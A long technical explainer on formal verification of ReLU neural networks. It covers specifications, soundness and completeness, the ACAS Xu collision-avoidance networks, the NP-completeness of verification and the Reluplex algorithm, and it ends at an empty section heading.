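# Formal verification of neural networks: the ACAS Xu case and the limits of proof

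## What does it mean to prove something about a neural network?

Formal verification is the branch of computer science concerned with proving mathematically that a program or circuit meets a written requirement. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces such proofs to 1949, when Alan Turing showed that a short routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. Researchers have since applied the idea to neural networks, which are programs whose numerical settings are learned from examples rather than chosen by a programmer. A proof about a trained network establishes that a statement about its outputs is true for every input in a given set. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

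Such proofs are in demand because developers train a network on a finite set of examples and expect it to behave correctly on all other inputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) points out that even a slight change to an input can produce an unexpected and wrong output, which is hard to accept in a system that steers an aircraft.

### The network and the property

In a feed-forward network, numbers enter at an input layer, pass through one or more hidden layers and leave at an output layer, without looping back. Each hidden node multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. The networks in this report use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as ReLU(x) = max(0, x). If a node's sum is positive, the node is active and passes the sum on unchanged; otherwise it is inactive and passes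 on zero. We can prove theorems about a trained network because its weights no longer change, which makes it an ordinary mathematical function f from a list of input numbers to a list of output numbers.

A very small network will serve for the rest of this section. It has one input x between 0 and 1, three hidden ReLU nodes, and one output, the score s:

s(x) = 1 − 6 ReLU(x − 0.25) + 12 ReLU(x − 0.5) − 6 ReLU(x − 0.75)

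Here x represents a rescaled measurement of an encounter between two aircraft. The advisory is "turn" when the score s is positive and "do not turn" otherwise. The score is 1 until x reaches 0.25, falls in a straight line to −0.5 at x = 0.5, climbs back to 1 at x = 0.75, and stays there.

A property consists of a precondition, which defines a set X of inputs, and a postcondition, which defines a set Y of acceptable outputs. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) write the property as the implication "if x belongs to X, then f(x) belongs to Y". Usually X is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input, and Y is defined by linear inequalities on the outputs. A property of this form does not describe how the network arrives at its output. For the small network, the property "for every x from 0 to 0.4, s(x) is positive" is true, but the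 property "for every x from 0 to 1, s(x) is positive" is false.

### Why a failed search can be a proof

A verifier, the program that decides such questions, does not try to confirm the good cases one by one. It looks for a counterexample, an input that lies in X but whose output falls outside Y. The two tasks are equivalent, since "every input in X is fine" is true exactly when "some input in X is not fine" is false. Logicians call a formula satisfiable if some choice of values makes it true, and from this come the two answers a verifier gives to the question "does a counterexample exist?". SAT means yes, and the property is violated. UNSAT means no, and the property is proved. (Newcomers tend to read these the wrong way round, because SAT sounds like good news.)

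The search is a proof only if it covers every point in X, and X normally contains infinitely many. An exhaustive search is still possible because a ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces. The small network has three hidden nodes, each active or inactive, which gives eight combinations. Only four of them can occur, because the node that switches on at 0.5 cannot be active while the node that switches on at 0.25 is inactive. Each of the four corresponds to one quarter of the interval from 0 to 1. Within each quarter s is a straight line, so it takes its lowest value at one of the ends.

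So three values are enough to prove the property on the range from 0 to 0.4: s(0) = 1, s(0.25) = 1 and s(0.4) = 0.1. All three are positive and the score is linear between them, so no x in the range gives a score of zero or less. The answer is UNSAT, and it covers every point in the range, including those where nobody has run the network. If the range is extended to 1, the same procedure finds a counterexample at x = 0.5, where s(0.5) = −0.5. Larger networks are difficult because of the number of combinations. Katz and colleagues note that splitting on every one of n ReLU nodes can produce 2ⁿ cases.

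In practice, the user gives the verifier the negation of the property to be proved. To check that the small network gives "turn" everywhere from 0 to 1, the user writes the constraints 0 ≤ x, x ≤ 1 and s ≤ 0. If the verifier returns UNSAT, the property holds. The common language for such queries is VNN-LIB. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) complain that its first version required users to do the negation by hand, and that a one-line robustness property for a small image grows into a couple of thousand lines of query. A mistake in any of those lines can result in a valid proof of a different property from the one the user intended.

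The first version of the language also had a more basic problem, which *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes. It had no formal semantics, meaning no fixed procedure for translating a query's text into the mathematical problem it stands for, and developers of different verifiers had implemented incompatible variants. Two tools could therefore return UNSAT on the same query and have proved different things. The second version has a grammar, a type system and a semantics, all of which the team also formalised in the proof assistant Agda.

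### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property. A verifier must be sound, because otherwise the answer UNSAT establishes nothing. Developers are often willing to give up completeness for speed. All the methods that Liu and colleagues survey are sound, but only some are complete.

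The small network shows how a sound method can fail to settle an easy question. The score is exactly 1 for every x from 0.75 to 1. A quick way to bound it over this range is to calculate limits for each node separately, then combine them as if the nodes varied independently. The first ReLU lies between 0.5 and 0.75, the second between 0.25 and 0.5, and the third between 0 and 0.25. Combining the worst cases gives a score between −2 and 4. These limits are correct, since they contain the true value, but they do not show that the score is positive, so the verifier has to answer "unknown". The limits are this loose because the method ignores the fact that all three nodes depend on the same x. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) describe the usual remedy in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. When the limits are too loose, a complete verifier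 splits the problem into smaller ones, for instance by fixing a node as active or inactive, and recalculates the limits for each part.

Anyone can check a counterexample by feeding it to the network and looking at the output, but an UNSAT answer is harder for an outsider to check because it comes with no single input to test. The rules of the field's annual competition reflect this difference, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers generally do not know the correct answers in advance, so when tools disagree, the tool that claims a violation must produce an input, and the organisers run the network on it. A false UNSAT therefore goes unpenalised if no other tool finds the counterexample.

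### What testing can and cannot do

People usually check a network by running it on many inputs and comparing the outputs with the desired ones. Each run shows only whether the network is right for that one input. The small network's failures fill the interval from x = 5/12 to x = 7/12, a sixth of the whole range, and ten inputs drawn at random will all miss it about 16% of the time.

That stretch can be made as narrow as one likes. For example, moving the outer two switching points to within 0.00015 of 0.5 and raising the weights from 6, 12 and 6 to 10,000, 20,000 and 10,000 shrinks it to one ten-thousandth of the range. The score still drops to −0.5 at x = 0.5, but a thousand random tests will miss the failures about nine times in ten. The exhaustive search is no harder than before, because the network still has only four linear pieces.

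An adversarial attack can work better than testing random inputs. It follows the slope of the network's output towards a violation of the property, and it often finds a counterexample quickly. But *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) stresses that failing to find a counterexample does not show that the property holds. On the flat parts of the small network, an attack has no slope to follow.

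Testing is still useful. If a network handles a thousand independent random inputs without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below roughly 0.3%, which is good enough for many purposes. But that bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. A proof rules out failures for every input in the set X, however rare they are and whoever chooses the input.

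### Four kinds of specification

A proof is only as informative as the property it establishes. Specifications in this field fall into four kinds, which differ a good deal in strength: agreement with a table, a logical property over a region, local robustness, and closed-loop safety.

The most modest property to prove is that a network agrees with a table at its grid points. Suppose the small network is meant to replace a table with two entries, "turn" at x = 0 and "turn" at x = 1. The score is 1 at both points, so the network agrees with the whole table. Two runs prove this, because a finite set of inputs can be tested exhaustively.

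But s(0.5) = −0.5, so the advisory there is "do not turn". The table has no entry at 0.5, so it can't settle whether this is an error. Someone has to add a rule for the inputs between entries. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* that ACAS Xu takes the continuous state of an encounter and looks up the nearest grid point. If the small table comes with the same rule, the right advisory is "turn" everywhere from 0 to 1, and the network is wrong on a sixth of the range. If the measurement can only be 0 or 1, like the position of a switch, the network is right on every input it will receive. Whether the same weights are correct therefore depends on the specification.

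For any finite table of this kind, however fine, there is a network that matches every entry but gives the opposite advisory somewhere between the grid points. This is because three ReLU nodes are enough to create a dip like the one above between any two neighbouring points.

A logical property over a continuous region closes the gap by covering every point in the region. One example is "For every x from 0 to 1, the advisory is turn." Another is the ACAS Xu requirement that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and closing in. A property can cover a whole region and still be weak. "For every x from 0 to 1, s(x) is at least −0.5" is true of the small network and easy to prove, but useless to a pilot. The ACAS Xu requirement excludes only one of five advisories, so a network could satisfy it and still advise a turn in the wrong direction.

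The strongest region property would specify the correct output, within some tolerance, for every input of interest. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) presents such a proof for a network that estimates a camera's offset and viewing angle. The proof was possible because the state of the scene determines the true answer for each image, so the specification could include that answer.

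Local robustness is a region property that does not specify a right answer. It requires the network to give the same answer for all inputs within a small distance of a given input. The small network is robust around x = 0 up to a distance of 0.4. It is also robust around x = 0.5 up to a distance of 1/12, but its answer there is "do not turn", which is wrong under the nearest-point rule. The value of a robustness result therefore depends on whether the answer at the centre is right.

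The other three kinds are open-loop properties because they concern single runs of the network. Closed-loop safety is the claim that the network and the aircraft together never reach an unsafe state over time. Stating this claim requires a model of how the aircraft moves in response to each advisory. Liu and colleagues don't cover closed-loop safety in their survey.

Closed-loop safety neither implies the open-loop properties nor follows from them. Suppose x starts at 0 and grows by 0.3 between one run of the network and the next, and the aircraft is safe as long as every advisory before x reaches 1 is "turn". The network then runs at 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the score is positive each time, and the aircraft is safe even though the property over the whole range is false. With steps of 0.25, the third run falls on x = 0.5 and the aircraft is not safe. A network that gave "turn" on every input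 would have the property over the whole range, but an aircraft that turned too slowly could still collide.

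## What is ACAS Xu, and why was its table turned into neural networks?

ACAS Xu is part of the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems, which the US Federal Aviation Administration set out to develop to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) that all large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry. TCAS uses a large collection of hand-written rules. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that these rules assume pilots respond in a fixed way. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, TCAS told one crew to climb, but an air traffic controller told them to descend. They obeyed the controller and hit an aircraft whose pilot was following TCAS.

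ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of numbers that a computer calculates in advance. *ACAS X*, a web page from the research computing centre MGHPCC, lists versions for different aircraft: Xa for airliners, Xu for large unmanned aircraft, sXu for small ones, and Xr for helicopters and urban air mobility. Xa tells pilots to climb or descend. The part of ACAS Xu that became a test case for verification gives horizontal advisories, meaning turns.

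### How a computer fills in the table

The designers treat an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a cost for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In ACAS X, a state describes the positions and motion of the two aircraft, and the actions are the advisories. Near mid-air collisions have a large cost and advisories a small one, with an extra cost for reversing the direction of an earlier advisory.

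The small penalties matter because a system that alerts constantly is of little use to a pilot. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that in some situations more than 80% of TCAS alerts occur during normal procedures that carry no risk of collision.

In an example with invented numbers, a collision has a cost of 1,000 and a turn advisory has a cost of 10. In state A, the probability of a collision in the next second is 5% if the aircraft flies straight on and 1% if it turns. Flying straight on has an expected cost of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, and turning has an expected cost of 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 20. The best advisory in A is therefore to turn, and the expected cost of A is 20.

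State B is one second earlier. If the aircraft flies straight on from B, it ends up in A with probability 0.3 and otherwise reaches safety at no cost. Flying on therefore has an expected cost of 0.3 × 20 = 6, while a turn has a cost of at least 10. So the best advisory in B is "clear of conflict", even though a collision is still possible. The optimised logic of ACAS X also delays alerts in some encounters. In a simplified model, Kochenderfer and colleagues found that it does this when the two aircraft are at almost the same altitude, because a moment later it will be clear which of them will end up above the other. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

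Working backwards like this from the possible collision is an example of dynamic programming. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the general rule in terms of rewards. Written with costs, and without the discount they apply to later steps, it is:

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Here s is a state, a is an advisory, and C(s, a) is the immediate cost of giving that advisory in that state. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ is the next state. The sum runs over all next states s′, and the minimum is over the advisories a′ available in s′. Q(s, a) is the expected total cost of giving advisory a now and choosing the best advisory at every later step. A computer calculates Q on the ground, before any flight. In the air, the system looks up the values of Q for the current state and gives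 the advisory with the lowest one.

The table is optimal only for the model used to compute it. Kochenderfer and colleagues found that an early version for airliners had a 40% lower overall alert rate than TCAS but issued 38% more advisories during approaches to parallel runways, which they had not included in the model.

### Seven inputs and five advisories

ACAS Xu describes an encounter using seven quantities. The units below come from *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018), and the number of grid values comes from Boniol and colleagues, who worked with the tables in 2026.

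| Input | Unit | Grid values |
|---|---|---|
| ρ, distance from ownship to intruder | feet | 41 |
| θ, angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians | 39 |
| ψ, heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians | 39 |
| Speed of the ownship | feet per second | 12 |
| Speed of the intruder | feet per second | 12 |
| τ, time until loss of vertical separation | seconds | 10 |
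| Previous advisory | degrees per second | 5 (one table each) |

The ownship is the aircraft that carries the system, and the intruder is the one it must avoid. The first five inputs describe the encounter as seen from above. The sixth, τ, is the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and τ = 0 means they already have. The system needs the previous advisory so that it does not keep switching between advisories.

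ACAS Xu can issue five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means that no avoiding turn is necessary. "Weak left" and "weak right" are turns at 1.5 degrees a second, and "strong left" and "strong right" are turns at 3.0 degrees a second. An aircraft following a strong advisory takes 30 seconds to turn 90 degrees.

The grid for one table has 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 × 10 = 89,799,840 states. Each state has five expected costs, one for each advisory. With a separate table for each of the five previous advisories, there are about 449 million states and 2.2 billion costs in total.

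Julian and colleagues give a smaller figure for the table they compressed: 120 million states, including all previous advisories. The 2026 tables must therefore be a different version from the one they trained their networks on, and any comparison has to allow for that difference.

The original papers also use opposite sign conventions. The 2018 paper uses scores and selects the highest, while the networks that Katz and colleagues verified output costs, and the lowest is selected. We use costs throughout.

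### Why the table was too large

Dynamic programming first produced a table of hundreds of gigabytes. The developers made it 180 times smaller by removing grid points where the values changed smoothly, but it still took up over 2 GB. Modern computers can easily hold that much, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues wanted a version that would run on older equipment. They estimated that anything below 120 MB would be small enough.

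Simpler kinds of compression did not shrink the table enough without making its advisories less accurate. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian, Lopez and colleagues tried folding the table along its symmetries and merging nearly identical parts. Even the most aggressive setting left 173 MB and changed the best advisory in 11.6% of states. Decision trees, which sort states by a series of yes-or-no questions, got more than 6% of states wrong when limited to 100 MB.

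A neural network needs much less space than the table because the aircraft has to store only the network's weights. The 2016 network had about 600,000 weights, which took up 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the table's size. Its best advisory differed from the table's in 2.07% of states.

### What the network learned to predict

The network takes the seven inputs and returns five numbers, its estimates of the costs in the table. ACAS Xu needs these costs, although a network that only named the best advisory would have been simpler to train. The system's sensors are imperfect, so it considers several states the aircraft might be in and averages their costs, weighted by probability, before choosing an advisory. It also has to combine costs when there are several intruders.

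Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The usual loss, squared error, doesn't take into account whether the network ranks the actions correctly. Suppose the table gives a left turn a score of 10 and a right turn a score of 11, where lower is better. One network predicts 9.4 and 11.6, and another predicts 10.6 and 10.4. All four predictions are off by 0.6, so both networks have the same squared error, but the second one turns the aircraft the wrong way.

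Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss. It penalises the network more heavily for overestimating the cost of the best advisory or underestimating the cost of any other, since these are the errors that can change which advisory is chosen. The extra factor is four times larger for the best advisory because every state has four others. The network kept 90–94% of the table's turn advisories with this loss, compared with 72–74% with the ordinary squared error.

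Julian and Kochenderfer later gave a formula for a version of this loss, for simplified systems of their own. For an error e, the loss is e² if the error is harmless and 40 × (e² + |e|) if the network underestimates the cost of a wrong advisory. If it overestimates the cost of the best advisory, the loss is 160 × (e² + |e|) when there are five advisories. With this formula, the first network in the example above has a loss of 0.72 and the second has a loss of 192.

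### From one network to 45

The single network was small enough but too slow. It took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory, and the system may have to handle up to 30 intruders within one second, which means running the network hundreds of times. Julian and colleagues first tried deleting connections, but they could remove only about 60% before the advisories changed badly, and that did not make the network fast enough.

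They then divided the table by previous advisory and by time to loss of vertical separation (τ). There are five previous advisories, and *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) lists nine intervals of τ, which makes 45 parts, each with its own small network. Those two of the seven inputs now only determine which network to run, so each network takes the other five: the distance, the two angles and the two speeds. Only one small network runs for each state, and the array of networks was slightly faster than the table.

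The networks that Katz and colleagues verified have six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each. That makes 13,305 weights and constants per network and just under 600,000 for all 45, so the whole set still fits in less than 3 MB.

### Testing in simulation

Julan, Lopez and colleagues ran the first large test of the single network. They simulated over 1.5 million encounters, with varied geometry and sensor noise, and compared the network's performance with the table's. They mainly wanted to know how often the aircraft had a near mid-air collision, which Julian and Kochenderfer define as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. This happened in 15.5 of every 100,000 encounters with the table and in 12.7 with the network. The network also gave slightly fewer alerts and reversed its advisories slightly less often.

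The network probably did better than the table it approximates because its output varies continuously, while the table jumps from one grid point to the next. In one simulated encounter, the network advised a left turn slightly earlier than the table did, and the aircraft passed safely in front of the intruder. With the table, the aircraft turned too late, changed direction, and came too close.

In 10 million encounters, the first array of 45 networks had 18.5 near mid-air collisions per 100,000, compared with 14.7 for the table. Julian and colleagues traced part of the problem to a penalty that makes the table's values jump sharply, because small networks represent sharp jumps badly. They removed the penalty from the training data and added it back by a formula after the network ran. They also trained the networks to allow for adjustments that ACAS Xu makes to the costs in flight. The final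 array had 14.5 near mid-air collisions per 100,000, but it reversed its advisories in 3.1% of encounters, compared with 2.7% for the table.

A gap of 0.2 per 100,000 is too small to show that the array is safer than the table, but it suggests that the two perform about equally well. The result also comes from slightly different networks, with 45 ReLUs in each layer instead of 50. The advisory now depends partly on code outside the network, which a proof about the network alone does not cover.

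Simulation results also depend on which encounters are chosen. The 2016 team noted that their set concentrated on near misses, and that a broader set might not show the same reduction in alerts. Simulating more encounters would help, but like any testing, it would leave the cases between them unchecked.

### An early prototype that suits proof

The 45 networks are for an early prototype. Julian and Kochenderfer say that the team trained them on an early version of the ACAS Xu table, and Clavière and colleagues describe them as an alternative to the lookup-table controller that the standards group RTCA SC-147 developed. Results about these networks are therefore not results about the standard system, including the 2017 proofs, the weak agreement on turns that Boniol and colleagues measured in five of the networks, and the results in Bak and Tran's *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early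 Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022).

The ACAS Xu prototype is an unusually good subject for proof. Each network has only five inputs, all physical quantities with known ranges. Choosing a range for each input therefore describes a set of encounters that a pilot would recognise, such as "the intruder is straight ahead, less than 2,000 feet away and flying towards us". It is easy to say which advisories would be wrong in those encounters and to write this as inequalities on the network's five output costs.

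The network is also trained on the complete table it is meant to replace, so every grid point has a reference answer. If a verifier finds an encounter where the network's advisory looks suspicious, an engineer can check what the table advises at the nearest grid point.

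## How can a solver check every input of a network?

A verifier could in principle check any ReLU network as we checked the small one, one linear piece at a time. Finding a counterexample within a piece means solving a list of linear inequalities. Standard algorithms do this quickly even with thousands of variables, but the number of pieces makes it difficult to check them all.

### How many cases there are

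Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, ways to label each one active or inactive. Most of these combinations cannot occur, just as four of the eight could not in the small network. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a limit on how many can occur, which depends on the number of inputs. A ReLU in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a flat boundary in the space of inputs. This boundary is a point if there is one input, a line if there are two, and a plane if there are three. With d inputs, n such boundaries cut the space into at most roughly nᵈ pieces. Each further layer of n ReLUs can cut every existing piece into at most roughly nᵈ more.

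An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so the 50 ReLUs in its first hidden layer divide the input space into at most 2,369,936 pieces. All six hidden layers together create at most 2,369,936⁶ pieces, or about 1.8 × 10³⁸. This is far fewer than 2³⁰⁰, but a computer checking a billion pieces a second would still need more than 10²¹ years to get through them. The true number may be much smaller, and a property usually concerns only part of the input space, but a practical verifier still has to rule out many pieces at once.

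### Why the problem is NP-complete

A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and one can quickly translate every other problem in NP into it. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give fast algorithms for all of them. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

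Katz and colleagues stated that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Their argument starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three terms, such as "a or b or not c". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true.

To turn a formula into a network, write 1 for true and 0 for false. The negation of x is then 1 − x, which is linear. A clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

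y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

If all three terms are 0, the ReLU gives 1 and y is 0. If at least one term is 1, the ReLU gives 0 and y is 1. The network's output is the sum of these y values over all m clauses. An input of zeros and ones can give an output of m exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast verifier would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

But the inputs of a network are real numbers, and fractions can break this translation. Take the two clauses "x or x or x" and "not x or not x or not x", which can't both be true. At x = 0.5 the terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so both clauses give y = 1 and the output is 2, as if the formula had a solution. Katz and colleagues added extra ReLUs that were supposed to keep every input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that this extra condition holds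 for every x from 0 to 1, so it excludes nothing. They replaced it with the requirement that

ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.5 = 0

which is true only at x = 0 and x = 1.

Sälzer and Lange also corrected the other half of the proof, which concerns the certificate. Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample itself as the certificate, without showing that it can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. The corrected proof uses a list of which ReLUs are active. The network is linear over the inputs that match the list, so a computer can quickly check whether any of them is a counterexample. Verification is therefore easy for any class of networks with a fixed maximum number of ReLUs.

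An UNSAT answer has no such certificate, as far as anyone knows. A list of active and inactive ReLUs identifies only one piece of the network, so it can't show that every piece lacks a solution.

### Small networks can be hard too

Verification stays hard even for very restricted networks. Sälzer and Lange prove that it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show that it is also NP-complete for networks with any number of layers but only four ReLUs per layer and one input between 0 and 1.

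With a single input, the network has to extract the truth values of all the variables from one number. Bournez and colleagues write that number in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and the digit 3 for false, so "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. Ordinary binary digits would not work, because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at one half and the output of a ReLU network can't jump. Leaving out the digits 0 and 2 creates gaps in which the output can change gradually. The problem becomes easy with one ReLU per layer. With two or three, it is not known whether verification over the whole interval is hard.

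The ACAS Xu networks have few inputs and few layers, which helps. If both numbers are fixed, the time needed to check the pieces one by one grows only as a power of the number of ReLUs per layer. But the exponent is the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers, which is 30 for ACAS Xu. Froese and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables.

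### What hardness says about a particular network

If no fast algorithm for NP-complete problems exists, every sound and complete verifier will be slow on some networks. The theorem does not identify those networks, and it gives no reason to think that the ACAS Xu networks are among them. A complete verifier can still prove or disprove every property, given enough time. Katz and colleagues expected poor worst-case performance but noted that solvers for other NP-complete problems often do well in practice.

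*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026), a single-author technical report, argues that hard-to-verify networks do not become easy when a little random noise is added to their weights. Their difficulty therefore does not depend on the weights fitting together exactly. The proof uses formulas in which either all the clauses can be true together or at least a tenth of them always fail. It turns each formula into a network with one hidden layer and weights between −1 and 1, then adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight. The output difference between the two kinds of formula and the total effect of the noise both grow in proportion to the number of clauses, but the output difference is larger. With 64 clauses, the probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most about 1 in 3,000.

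So noise alone does not guarantee easy verification, under an assumption slightly stronger than the usual one that NP-complete problems have no fast algorithm. But these networks still come from logical formulas, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. One has to run a verifier on a trained network to find out how hard it is.

### The simplex method

Reluplex, the algorithm that Katz and colleagues used on ACAS Xu, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for deciding whether a set of linear constraints has a solution. The name stands for "ReLU with simplex".

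The constraints are linear equations between variables and a lower and an upper bound for each variable. Simplex keeps a value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their bounds, and the algorithm tries to bring them inside.

Simplex divides the variables into two groups. Non-basic variables can change directly. Each basic variable has an equation that expresses it in terms of the non-basic ones, so it changes only when they do. If a non-basic variable is out of bounds, simplex moves it back. If a basic variable is out of bounds, simplex looks in its equation for a non-basic variable that can move in the direction needed to correct it without breaking its own bounds. Simplex then rearranges the equation so that the two variables exchange roles, a step called a pivot, and moves the out-of-bounds variable back. This may push other variables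 out of bounds, which simplex must then correct.

The search ends with a solution if every variable is within its bounds. It ends without one if some basic variable is out of bounds and the other variables in its equation can't move it any closer without breaking their own bounds. Suppose u = v + w, where v and w can each be at most 1 and u must be at least 3. Once v and w have both reached 1, u is 2 and cannot rise. The equation and the three bounds prove that there is no solution.

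### How Reluplex handles ReLUs

Simplex cannot handle a ReLU directly because max(0, x) is not linear. Each ReLU can be split into two linear cases, active and inactive, but splitting every ReLU at the start produces the 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex therefore delays each split for as long as possible.

Reluplex represents each ReLU by a pair of variables. The backward-facing variable is the sum that enters the node, and linear equations connect it to the previous layer. The forward-facing variable is the value the node passes on, and linear equations connect it to the next layer. In a solution, the forward-facing variable must equal the ReLU of the backward-facing one. During the search, a pair may break this rule, much as simplex allows a variable to be out of bounds.

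The search repeats the following steps:

1. Use simplex to bring every variable within its bounds. If that proves impossible, this branch of the search has no solution.
2. Look for a pair that breaks the ReLU rule. If there is none, the current values are a solution and the answer is SAT.
3. Repair a broken pair, either by setting the forward-facing variable to the ReLU of the backward-facing one, or by setting the backward-facing variable equal to the forward-facing one. If the variable to be changed is basic, pivot first. Then return to step 1, since the repair may have pushed something else out of bounds.
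4. Keep a count of the repairs and pivots for each pair. When the count for a pair reaches five, split the search into two branches. In one the backward-facing variable must be at least 0, so the ReLU is active, and in the other it must be at most 0, so the ReLU is inactive.

Katz and colleagues found by experiment that five worked well. The limit is meant to confine splitting to the few ReLUs that keep breaking.

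### An example with two ReLUs

Katz and colleagues illustrate the algorithm on a network with one input x, two hidden ReLUs and one output y. Here p and q are the backward-facing variables, and P and Q are the corresponding forward-facing ones:

p = x, q = −x, y = P + Q

with P = ReLU(p) and Q = ReLU(q). The paper describes the output of this network as always identical to its input. By these equations, however, the output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is |x|, the absolute value of x. It equals the input only when x is zero or positive. The mistake does not affect the example, which uses only inputs from 0 to 1.

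The query is whether some x from 0 to 1 gives an output from 0.5 to 1. All values start at zero. For each linear equation, Reluplex adds an auxiliary variable equal to the difference between the two sides and sets its lower and upper bounds to 0. If an equation fails, its auxiliary variable is therefore out of bounds.

| Step | x | p | P | q | Q | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
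| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y is not P + Q |
| Raise P | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | P is not ReLU(p) |
| Raise p | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | p is not x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | q is not −x |
| Lower q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Nothing |

The answer is SAT, with x = 0.5 and y = 0.5. This x would be a counterexample to the property "the output is below 0.5 for every input from 0 to 1". Only one step, raising p, repaired a ReLU. The others were ordinary simplex steps, and the search never had to split.

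### Refuting a query with bounds

Suppose the query asks instead for an output from 2 to 3, with x still between 0 and 1. No such input exists, and Reluplex can prove this by bound tightening, which uses the known bounds of some variables to calculate narrower bounds for others. To find the largest possible value of a sum, for example, it takes the upper bound of every variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of every variable with a negative one. For this query the calculation goes as follows:

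- x lies between 0 and 1, so p lies between 0 and 1, and so does P.
- q = −x lies between −1 and 0, so Q is 0.
- y = P + Q therefore lies between 0 and 1.

The query requires y to be at least 2, but y can be at most 1, so the answer is UNSAT. These three lines are a complete proof and need no split.

Bounds alone are not always enough. In the small network, if x can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, then P and Q each lie between 0 and 1, so the upper bound for y is 2, although y equals |x| and never exceeds 1. The bounds therefore can't rule out an output of exactly 2. Repairs can't rule it out either, because they can only find a solution, and none exists.

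The solver can answer the query by splitting on the first ReLU. If that ReLU is active, x is at least 0, so q is at most 0, Q is 0 and y is at most 1. If it is inactive, P is 0 and y equals Q, which is again at most 1. Both branches contradict the requirement that y be at least 2, so the answer is UNSAT. In the active branch, the new bound on x makes the second ReLU inactive, so the solver doesn't need to split on it.

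The same effect made the ACAS Xu networks manageable. Katz and colleagues often observed that after they had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tightened bounds fixed all the others. For a network with 300 ReLUs, that is about 30 splits, which can still lead to a billion branches, but far fewer than 2³⁰⁰. Tightening takes time, so the program tightened the bounds of one variable after each pivot and went through all the equations only once every few thousand pivots.

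Reluplex can also use contradictions between bounds to skip branches. Suppose the search is eight splits deep when it finds a variable whose lower bound exceeds its upper bound. If the contradiction already follows from the first five splits, it would recur in every branch of splits six, seven and eight. Reluplex therefore discards those three splits and moves directly to the other branch of split five, rather than undoing only the eighth split. This technique, called conflict analysis, comes from solvers for logical formulas.

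### Why the answers are correct

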